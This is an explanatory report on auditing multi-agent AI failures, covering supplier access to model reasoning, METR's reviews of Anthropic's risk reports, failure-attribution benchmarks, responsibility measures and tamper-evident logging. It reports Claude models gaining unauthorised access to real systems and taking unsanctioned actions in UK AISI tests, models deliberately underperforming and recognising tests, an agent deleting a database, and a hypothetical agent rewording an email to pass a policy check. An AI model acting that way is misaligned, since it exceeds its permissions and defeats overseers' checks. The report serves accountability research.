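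The results differ from those of the exercise by Marks and colleagues, where the only team without the weights and data failed. Training data may explain much of the difference, because the AuditBench investigator had none to search. The investigator was also less capable than the best current models, and a better one might get more from the same internal measurements. But in a 2025 exercise cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box testing failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

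These methods are better for generating hypotheses than for proving them. The AuditBench investigator used a feature related to governance to decide what to ask, and the model's answers supplied the evidence. Both exercises also looked for general tendencies. Finding that the refund agent's model tends to please customers would make that a more plausible explanation for the £240 refund, but would not rule out the old policy page as the cause. To explain that one decision, the auditor would have to restore the original inputs, identify the relevant internal activity, change it and see whether the refunds stopped. This would require the model's weights and the shop's records, and usually no single company has both.

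### What suppliers let an outsider see

The model company holds the weights and training data, and it also controls how much of the reasoning leaves its servers. If it sends the harness only a summary, even a perfect trace contains only that summary, and the full text exists only if the model company kept it. An auditor can learn from a summary what the model was working on, but can't reliably tell whether the reasoning mentioned the old policy page, because a short summary might leave it out.

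Davies and Bearman rated all three leading companies "partial" for third-party access to the model's full reasoning and details of its architecture. A partial rating can mean, for example, that a company provides summaries when the full text is needed. The companies received full marks only for reporting how much access to the reasoning improves monitoring, but they used different tasks and measures, so a buyer could not easily compare the companies.

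Companies have good reasons to withhold the full text. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend access only for qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments. Kirgis and colleagues propose something similar for agent logs, with private details removed. A small shop's auditor might not qualify under either scheme.

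Some outsiders already get more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to internal models and their full reasoning under agreed terms. A deployer can also avoid part of the problem by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where it can save all the reasoning and examine the internals. It usually still lacks the training data.

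Even when the instructions are the likely cause, an auditor may struggle to reconstruct exactly what the model received. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this can be difficult because the text can come from the task, the harness and the model provider's standing instructions. An unexpected refund might result from a provider's instruction that neither the shop nor the harness vendor has seen.

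Anthropic's investigation of its own models illustrates how much evidence a model company can hold. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testing environment should have had no internet connection but did. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts the search had missed, an omission it noticed only while assembling material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

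No customer could have carried out that search. Outside review also helped, because preparing evidence for METR exposed a gap in Anthropic's own investigation. But using Claude to review records of Claude models calls the review's independence into question, and outsiders cannot check the conclusion without the same transcripts.

Outsiders are in a stronger position when they run the agent themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The institute observed these actions firsthand and published a report before Anthropic, the model's maker, published its explanation.

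### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

As an outside reviewer working with Anthropic, METR had to rely on evidence from the supplier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report makes a chain of claims about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Two of these claims are that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and very probably have no severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

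Anthropic's report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR then reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's account of its tests and did not investigate the models.

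Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the same methods might also indicate low risk for a more capable model that was dangerous.

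The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who saw only the public report could come away with too favourable a view of that monitoring.

Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its pre-publication comments but did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a right of veto makes the whole series harder to judge, because readers might never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

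METR had much deeper access for two reports on AI's role in speeding up AI research, both published on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers.

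METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers of the October review could see everything the reviewers wrote, but those reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's report. The November reviewers saw far more, but readers have to take most of their best evidence on trust. A deployer in a dispute with its model supplier could face the same choice. It might get a confidential reviewer who can examine the full reasoning and the weights but cannot show the other side's lawyers what led to the conclusion.

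## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure: the Who&When benchmark and its successors

An auditor has to find a suspicious step before examining the model's reasoning there. Finding it is difficult when several AI agents share a task, because one log may contain more than a hundred steps. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact or misdirected message can spread through later exchanges and hide the original mistake.

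Automated failure attribution uses a language model, or a program trained for the purpose, to look for the mistake that caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced Who&When, a test set of 184 logs of failed runs. For each log, the program must identify the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

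### The definition

Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let the rest of the run change accordingly. Call the new run τ^(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the decisive error.

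This is the but-for test applied to single steps, with the earliest step chosen when more than one passes. That rule suits a developer who wants to know what to fix first, but it suits an auditor less well because the earliest cause is not necessarily the one that somebody had most reason to prevent.

The definition is also vague about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which would also repair any unrelated mistake later in the run. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reruns the system from the corrected step, so a later mistake could still make the run fail. Experts labelled Who&When by reading the logs, so the labels are their judgements about what a correction would have done.

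### One log, read in three ways

Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with a team of five agents. The customer with the 45-day-old coffee machine writes in, and the correct decision is again to refuse the refund.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks the orders agent about the coffee machine |
| 2 | Orders | Reports £240, delivered 45 days ago, and misspells the customer's name |
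| 3 | Coordinator | Asks the policy agent for the time limit on returns |
| 4 | Policy | Finds both policy pages and reports the old limit of 60 days |
| 5 | Coordinator | Decides that the customer qualifies and asks the checker to confirm |
| 6 | Checker | Confirms that 45 is less than 60, without opening the policy pages |
| 7 | Payments | Refunds £240 |
| 8 | Coordinator | Tells the customer |

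Correcting the misspelling at step 2 would not have changed the outcome. Correcting either step 4 or step 6 would have led to a refusal. Step 4 comes first, so the policy agent made the decisive error.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the agent and the step that caused a failure. In the simplest, the model reads the request and the whole log at once, then names both. It can connect the payment at step 7 with the 60-day limit at step 4. In a long log, however, it may pick the right agent but the wrong one of that agent's many steps.

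The model can also read step by step, judging each step before it receives the next. It starts with the request and step 1, and moves on only if it finds no mistake. A strict model would stop at the misspelling and blame the orders agent. A more lenient one would stop at step 4, without reading what the checker did.

The third method is halving. The model reads all eight steps and decides whether the mistake is in steps 1–4 or steps 5–8. If it chooses steps 1–4, it then sees only those steps and chooses between 1–2 and 3–4. If it chooses 3–4, it then chooses between 3 and 4. Three questions are enough for 8 steps, and seven for 128. But the model can't recover from a wrong choice. If the payment leads it to choose steps 5–8, it never sees step 4 again. If each answer were right 80% of the time, the model would find the error in about 51% of 8-step logs (0.8³) but only 21% of 128-step logs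 (0.8⁷).

### The 2025 results

The logs came from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent had assembled 126 of them automatically, and people had designed the other, Magentic-One. All had failed to answer questions from two existing tests of AI assistants. Logs from the CaptainAgent systems have at most 10 steps, while Magentic-One's have up to 130. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels and settled those by discussion.

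With GPT-4o as the judge, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent, from reading the whole log at once, and 14.2% for identifying the step, from reading the log one step at a time. Repeatedly halving the log to locate the error ranked between these two methods on both measures. The figures are averages over short and long logs, and over tests in which the judge did and did not have the correct answer to the original question.

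Averaged the same way, picking a step at random would be right about 11.6% of the time, so 14.2% is barely better than guessing. Reading the whole log was worse than guessing, at 8.7%. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

An auditor may not need the exact step, though. On the long logs, reading the whole log came within five steps of the right one in 43% of cases, which would tell a person where to start. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures across these logs. A deployer with hundreds of failures could therefore learn which agent to repair first, even if the answers for individual failures were too unreliable to settle a dispute about one refund.

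### What improved in 2026

Some of the improvement since then comes from better models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a plain prompt. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of short logs and 82% of long ones. The best results for the step were 52% on short logs, from GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39% on long ones, from Claude Opus 4.8. The percentages suggest that the test used 63 short and 28 long logs, about half the benchmark. If so, the 39% represents 11 logs and has a margin of error of about 18 points.

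Zheng and colleagues also argue that small models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of a small Qwen model found the right step in 48% of short logs, while the same model found it in 14% when given the best prompt. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier learned from labelled examples and may have picked up regularities in where mistakes tend to occur.

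In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the steps that may have caused the failure and draws a graph of which steps depended on which. A second model starts from the most likely cause, follows the graph in both directions, and estimates how much closer correcting each step would have brought the run to the right answer. The method doesn't rerun the agents to test these corrections, so the estimates are the model's guesses. It takes about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 for a single prompt.

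Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model that assesses each step using the neighbouring steps and the behaviour of the agent that took it. On new logs from the dataset used for training, it identified the right agent in 81% of cases and the right step in 63%. On Who&When, without further training, the figures fell to 46% and 20%. But adding its predictions to the prompt of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised that model's accuracy from 59% to 67% for the agent and from 22% to 43% for the step.

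The ReCast method of Jin and colleagues instead trains a small network on the internal activity of an open-weight model as it reads the log. The table compares how accurately these methods identify the exact step that caused the failure on Who&When. Some of the combined figures are calculated from the published results for short and long logs. For ASCon, the figures for short and long logs are calculated using the published combined result.

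| Source and method | Short logs | Long logs | All logs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step with GPT-4o | 26% | 7% | 20% | Correct answer supplied |
| Wang and colleagues, DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 22% | 43% | Correct answer supplied |
| Jiang and colleagues, ASCon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 33% | 43% | Trained on other logs; apparently no correct answer supplied |
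| Jin and colleagues, ReCast | 45% | 33% | 42% | Trained on other logs |
| Zheng and colleagues, plain prompt with GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 47% | Apparently about half the logs |

Accuracy has roughly doubled since 2025, but all of these methods still name the wrong step more often than the right one. It also matters whether the auditor knows the correct outcome. An auditor of the refund knows that it should have been refused and could supply that answer. In a dispute over a rejected job application, the parties may disagree about what the correct outcome was.

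*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) made a fairer comparison by rerunning ten earlier methods, including DCFA, under the same conditions. Its own method starts from the final result, follows the handoffs between agents backwards, and gives the model detailed records of only the steps that seem relevant. In the four main comparisons, this method was 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best competitor and processed 66% to 90% less text. The reduction in text probably matters more than the small gain in accuracy, since the logs in one of the paper's two test sets average 156 steps.

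Some tools score much higher, but mostly on data similar to their training data. ReCast found the right step in 91% of cases on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where random guessing scores 26%, but it had trained on other logs from the same benchmark. ASCon did well on data from *AgenTracer* (2025), whose automated pipeline produces labelled failures partly by planting faults in successful runs. Planting a fault makes the label more certain, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Before using such a tool, a deployer should test it on failures from its own system that people have already explained.

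### Logs that leave out what the agents read

Who&When mostly records what the agents wrote and omits the full instructions and documents that each one received. If the refund log were recorded this way, step 4 might contain only the sentence "The limit is 60 days", which looks fine. The auditor couldn't tell whether the policy agent had ignored the new page or had never received it. Ignoring the page would point to a problem with the model or its instructions, while never receiving it would point to the search software, which may come from another supplier.

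*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers cannot reliably attribute responsibility from logs of this kind. The paper's alternative benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three systems, with each agent's inputs and configuration and the software needed to rerun the systems.

They then tested how much the extra evidence helped. With complete records, an AI agent that could search the trace named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and configuration, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the AI agent also rerun the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. This method replayed single steps, so more thorough replay might help more. Still, an auditor choosing what to request first should probably ask for the inputs.

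Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 8% when the decisive error fell in the first third of the log, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often has no visible effect until much later, when another agent fails to carry it out. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) studies the same problem by planting faults and testing whether the visible trace is enough to distinguish a fault's origin from its later symptoms.

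Chen and colleagues also label errors differently. If a later agent was assigned to catch a mistake and missed it, they place the decisive error at the missed check. If the shop had told the checker to verify the policy as well as the sum, the decisive error in the refund log would move from step 4 to step 6, and the blame from the policy agent to the checker, even though the events would be the same. The rule seems sensible, but it makes the answer to what looked like a purely causal question depend on the agents' assigned duties.

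### Experts who choose different steps

Even with a complete log, experts may disagree about which steps caused the failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, exactly two marked 28%, and only one marked the remaining 56%.

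In and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. In one of their examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code, so they disagree about which step went wrong. In and colleagues conclude that models do poorly on Who&When mainly because it accepts only one step as correct. In their own test, they ask a model several times, rank the steps by how often it marks them, and compare the ranking with the experts'. On the longer logs, the best single model scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

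The evidence of disagreement is convincing, but it doesn't show that the models are good at the task. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may be about how small a mistake is worth marking rather than which mistake was decisive. The ranking score also gives credit for partial matches, so a model could score well without naming the step that mattered most. Chen and colleagues measured their experts' agreement before any discussion as 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is far from perfect, but high enough to suggest that some answers are better than others.

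If the shop and the harness vendor each hired an expert, the two experts could in good faith choose different steps. An audit report should therefore list the plausible candidates and state what each expert thinks the agents should have done. Software could help. A study by In and colleagues found that models from different companies disagreed with one another more than repeated runs of one model did, and that combining them produced better rankings. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, traces it back through the log, and allows for several root causes. It reports relative gains on Who&When of 36.59% for short logs and 13.51% for long ones. The larger gain would raise an accuracy of 30% to about 41%.

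### Dividing responsibility among several faults

Finding the agent that caused a failure still doesn't identify the company responsible, because one agent can combine parts from several suppliers and several agents can share one model. For example, every agent in the automatically assembled Who&When teams ran on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic tool rather than "an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability".

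Identifying a single decisive error also assigns all responsibility to one step, although several faults may have contributed. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that cause becomes decisive. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority scores 1 because no other votes need to change.

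Suppose the harness vendor's instructions to refund every regular customer and the shop's old policy page are each enough to cause the refund. Correcting only one of them wouldn't prevent it, so neither passes the but-for test, and the run has no decisive error under the 2025 definition. For failures that no single correction can reverse, Wang and colleagues extend the definition to choose the correction that reduces the failure most, but here neither correction alone reduces it at all. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the page becomes decisive once someone has corrected the instructions. That is one other change, so k = 1 and the page scores 1/2. The instructions score 1/2 for the same reason.

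Now suppose the loss required three faults: the shop left the old page online, the harness vendor's search didn't filter out old documents, and the payment company didn't compare the refund with the order date. Correcting any one of them would have prevented the loss, so k = 0 for each fault and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3, so they can't serve as shares of a £240 bill.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, can also divide responsibility for a harm among the faults behind it. The faults are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each fault's share is the proportion of orders in which adding it brings about the harm. Three faults have six possible orders. If all three are needed, the harm occurs when the last one is added, and each fault comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. If there are two faults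 and either is enough, the first one added causes the harm, so each gets 1/2.

| Pattern of faults | But-for test | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two is enough | Neither passes | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| All three are needed | All pass | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| A is needed, together with either B or C | Only A passes | A: 1; B and C: 1/2 each | A: 2/3; B and C: 1/6 each |

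The measures can distinguish a fault that was essential from one that had a substitute, as the last row shows. But they use only the pattern of causes, so swapping the companies' names would not change any score. In the case with three needed faults, the shop and the payment company get the same score, even though the shop wrote the returns policy and the payment company may never have seen it.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, blame, which averages the score over the situations that a party thought possible. This could reduce the payment company's figure, but it wouldn't settle whether the company should have asked about the policy or was entitled to rely on the shop.

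The shares also depend on how the auditor counts the faults. Suppose the auditor counts the vendor's failing as two faults, a missing filter and a missing warning about conflicting documents, and either safeguard would have stopped the refund. Each of the four needed faults then has a share of 1/4, so the vendor's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the shop's falls from 1/3 to 1/4, although the incident is the same.

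The auditor could add many more omissions to the list. For example, the model company could have trained its model to ask about conflicting documents, and the customer's bank could have held the payment for a day. If either step would have prevented the loss, its omission also scores 1 once listed. By the same reasoning, all four companies in the PocketOS case would probably score 1 for at least part of the harm. To decide which omissions to list, an auditor has to know what each supplier was supposed to do, which can't be calculated from the log.

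## Records that can be checked later: the "Auditable Agents" proposal and signed delegation

An auditor can find the decisive error in a log only if somebody kept the log and nobody has altered it. To divide responsibility, the auditor also needs a record of what each company had permission to do. European law requires logging for high-risk AI systems, but a log can still be useless to an auditor. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out what an agent system must record to support a defensible finding. They want companies to plan these records when they design the system, because nobody can later recover details that were not recorded.

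### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues give the example of a business agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email gave away details the business should have kept private. They write a complete audit finding about such a case as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the verdict on whether it broke a policy, r is whoever was responsible, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has changed the evidence. Each part depends on a different condition.

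**Recoverable actions.** A log may show that an agent queried the customer database but omit the text of the query and the data returned. The auditor then can't tell whether the agent fetched one customer's data or everyone's. Because a log could list every action and still omit almost all the details, Nian and colleagues separately measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details recorded for each action.

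**Coverage of the whole run.** Suppose a policy check blocked the first email the agent tried to send, the agent changed the text, and a person approved the new version. A log containing only the database query and the final email would make this look like an ordinary run. If the log also showed the blocked attempt, the auditor would ask whether the agent had reworded the email to get past the check. When a log contains no approval, it may be unclear whether nobody approved the email or nobody recorded the approval, a difficulty that Nian and colleagues leave open.

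**Checkable policy.** The log has to contain the facts that someone would need to apply the company's rules to the run.

**Attributable responsibility** requires that the auditor be able to follow the delegation chain, along which authority to act passes from a person through agents and tools to the final action. If one agent hands the task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, a log of the final call alone won't show who started the task or how the add-on became involved.

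Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection against tampering with logs. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, an append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, a hash chain links the entries so that any change can be detected. At the fourth, digital signatures let an outsider check the log without relying on the company that kept it. Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

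Nian and colleagues don't say how well records must score on these conditions, so each company has to set its own threshold. The proposal is more useful as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail standard for that reason.

### How one missing field can defeat an audit

Suppose the company requires a person to approve any email containing customer data before the agent sends it. To check whether this rule was followed, an auditor needs to know whether the email contained customer data, whether a person approved it, and when it was approved and sent.

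Let F be the set of fields that the policy requires, and let R be all the fields that the relevant log entries contain between them. The log can settle whether the agent complied only if

F ⊆ R,

meaning that every required field appears somewhere in the relevant entries. If even one is missing from all of them, the policy is undecidable from the log. If the software never recorded approvals, a company that logged a million emails would have a million undecidable cases.

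Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it matters in practice because somebody has to choose the log's fields before anything goes wrong. That is often the harness vendor, who may not know the deployer's policies. The result applies only to the log, so the auditor might still find the approval elsewhere, such as in an employee's inbox.

The argument also covers only rules that a program can apply mechanically. A rule against disclosing anything that "could identify the customer" requires judgement, because a postcode and a date of birth might together identify someone even if neither would alone.

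### A hash chain in three entries

In a hash chain, each log entry has a hash, or fingerprint, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a working program that does this with SHA-256, a standard hash function. For the first entry, the program uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous fingerprint.

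A much weaker rule is enough to show the idea. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The fixed starting value is 11.

| Entry | What it records | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads 12 customer records | 7 × 11 + 12 = 89 | 89 |
| 2 | An employee approves an email containing 1 record | 7 × 89 + 1 = 624 | 24 |
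| 3 | The agent sends an email containing 12 records | 7 × 24 + 12 = 180 | 80 |

After the complaint, someone at the company changes entry 2 so that the employee appears to have approved all 12 records. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 89 + 12 = 635, so the fingerprint is 35, which doesn't match the 24 in the log. If the forger also changes the 24 to 35, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the calculation now gives 57 instead of 80.

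The forger could go on to replace the 80 with 57, and the chain would be consistent again. A hash chain therefore offers little protection against someone who controls the entire log, unless an outsider holds a copy of the last fingerprint. The outsider's copy also exposes missing entries at the end. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain shows whether anyone has cut it short, but without entry 3 the first two entries still form a valid chain. (With this toy rule, a forger could also change the 1 in entry 2 to 101 without affecting the fingerprint. SHA-256 makes finding such a substitute practically impossible.)

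A digital signature makes forgery harder because only someone with the private key can produce it, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. A forger without the private key could recalculate the fingerprints but couldn't sign them.

These checks can't detect an entry that was false from the start. Suppose a bug in the harness recorded the approval as covering 12 records when the employee had approved only one. The fingerprints would have been 89, 35 and 57 from the beginning, and every check would succeed. A signature would at least identify whose software wrote the false entry. But Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added after an incident can't show that nobody changed the log before it was signed.

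It would help more if the employee had signed the approval separately. The approval would then not match the harness vendor's log, and the auditor would know to investigate the mismatch.

### What the three studies found

Nian and colleagues support their proposal with separate studies of what a company can do before deployment, during a run and afterwards.

A company can scan its code before deployment. The researchers' scanner reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects and classed 44% as critical. Most (64%) concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that a project with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This is plausible, but security weaknesses are only indirect evidence of missing or unreliable records. There may also be fewer than 617 real problems, since the scanner placed only 134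 findings in its highest confidence tier. A later version classed 90% of its initial findings in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, as likely false positives.

During a run, software can intercept each tool call, check it against the company's policies and write a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of them. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so this is good evidence that signed logging need not slow an agent noticeably. However, the software recorded only part of the delegation chain. It captured the component that made the call more reliably than whoever had started the task.

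The study of recovery after the fact tests whether an auditor can tell which agent wrote which part of a text when the logs are missing. The method slightly shifts each agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can look for these patterns in the finished text. With teams of four to six agents, the method identified which agent wrote each token (the small pieces in which a model writes) with an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867.

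When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, only 21.5% to 24.5% of the method's attributions were correct. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. Rival methods scored 0% to 4.2%, which suggests that scoring well on this measure is harder than guessing the right agent, but the result is still far too weak to support a claim against a supplier. Someone must also install the method before the agents write anything, so it would not help a company that had neither kept logs nor prepared for their loss.

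Nian and colleagues describe the three studies as complementary rather than as a single matched benchmark. All three use the researchers' own tools, and none includes a complete audit of a deployed system. The studies make it plausible that better records are needed and can be kept without too much delay, but they don't show that an auditor with such records would reach the right conclusion.

### Why records break between companies

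A company can keep good records and still be unable to connect them with another company's. Suppose the refund agent's harness vendor files each run under a run number, while the payment company files each refund under a payment number. If neither log contains the other's number, an auditor has to match entries by time and amount, which is hard if the shop makes hundreds of refunds a day. Nian and colleagues add that people routinely copy agents' output into reports, emails and other systems, where details of its origin get lost.

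Login systems cause another break. Many services use a standard called OAuth 2.0 to let a program act in a person's account. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the standard assumes that a person consents at the time and that a single program then contacts a single service. Agents may act long after anyone was present and call several services in a row. Businesses that use the standard unchanged either let the agent reuse the person's token, so the service's log shows the person and not the agent, or give the agent a broad, permanent key. PocketOS's Railway token was a broad key that let the agent delete a database.

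#### Shared identifiers

Ojewale and colleagues propose a common format for log entries. Each entry would include a time, the person or program that acted, and stable identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. If the model company, the harness vendor and the shop used the same identifier for the model's March release, an auditor could collect the entries about that release from all three logs and put them in order.

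The proposal also calls for recording people's decisions. In one of its invented cases, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's log would show which version was running, who had approved it and for which customers, and whether anyone had waived a control. These records would help establish whether the bank should have prevented the harm, because a waiver shows that somebody knew about a risk and accepted it.

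Nian and colleagues object that the format covers the life of a model better than the steps of an agent's run, such as tool calls and retries. That seems a fair criticism. For the refund, the most useful identifier would be one for the run itself, which every company would copy into its own log. Ojewale and colleagues' program also keeps its log in a single file, so the exchange between companies has been designed but not built. Nian and colleagues list combining several companies' partial records into a joint finding among the unsolved problems.

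#### Signed delegation

Identifiers can connect records without showing who had permission to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person who delegates a task to an agent should sign a statement of what the agent may do. The proposal would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming identity. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A delegation token links them and limits what the agent may do. The permission can expire, and the user can revoke it.

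For the shop's team of refund agents, the chain might look like this:

1. The shop permits the coordinator to issue refunds of up to £300 until Friday.
2. The coordinator permits the payments agent to refund up to £240 on this order within ten minutes.
3. The payments agent asks the payment company for a £240 refund and attaches both permissions.

The payment company checks the signatures and confirms that each permission is no wider than the one before, so it would reject an attempt by the coordinator to authorise a £400 refund. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the identity standard, requires validating the whole chain and preventing anyone from passing on more authority than they have.

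*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that used it. The payment company's log would then show that an agent had made the request for the shop. South and colleagues would also let a token describe the agent's limitations. In their example, a doctor's agent that can read only text makes a diagnosis without reviewing a specialist's video. If the token had listed this limitation, the patient portal could have asked a person to review the video.

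Signed delegation would have helped PocketOS only if Railway had offered a permission limited to web addresses. A signed delegation records what an agent was permitted to do at the outset, so an auditor still needs a log of what the agent did next.

### One purchase through Google's payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed delegation to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses the term "mandate" for a signed permission. An open mandate sets limits in advance, and a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase.

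The sample order in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is for a pair of $199 sneakers from a named shop. Suppose the user sets a limit of $200 and leaves the agent to complete the purchase:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, which names the sneakers and the shop, and an open Payment Mandate with the $200 limit.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the user both drafts. The user confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint scan, and the software behind the screen signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key so that another agent can't use them. The sample Checkout Mandate expires after an hour.
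3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of the order, including the $199 price and a 30-day returns policy.
4. The agent creates a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. It puts the hash of the shop's signed order in both and signs them with its own key.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandates against the $200 limit and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
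6. The shop checks the order against the Checkout Mandates. Its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to the same order and takes the money. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

In a dispute, an adjudicator recalculates the hash of the order, compares it with the hashes in the closed mandates, and matches each receipt to its mandate. If the shop had changed the price to $249 after the agent signed, the hashes would no longer match. The payment companies don't need to see what the user bought, because the hash links the payment to the order.

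The signature in step 2 may come from the company that provides the agent, since AP2 allows that company to sign instead of the user. The sample mandate appears to use the company's key. Such a signature proves that the provider reported the user's consent, so in a dispute between the user and the provider it would be weaker evidence than the user's own signature.

#### Adoption and liability in 2026

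More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, supported AP2 at its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Their support doesn't show how many people use it to buy things. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

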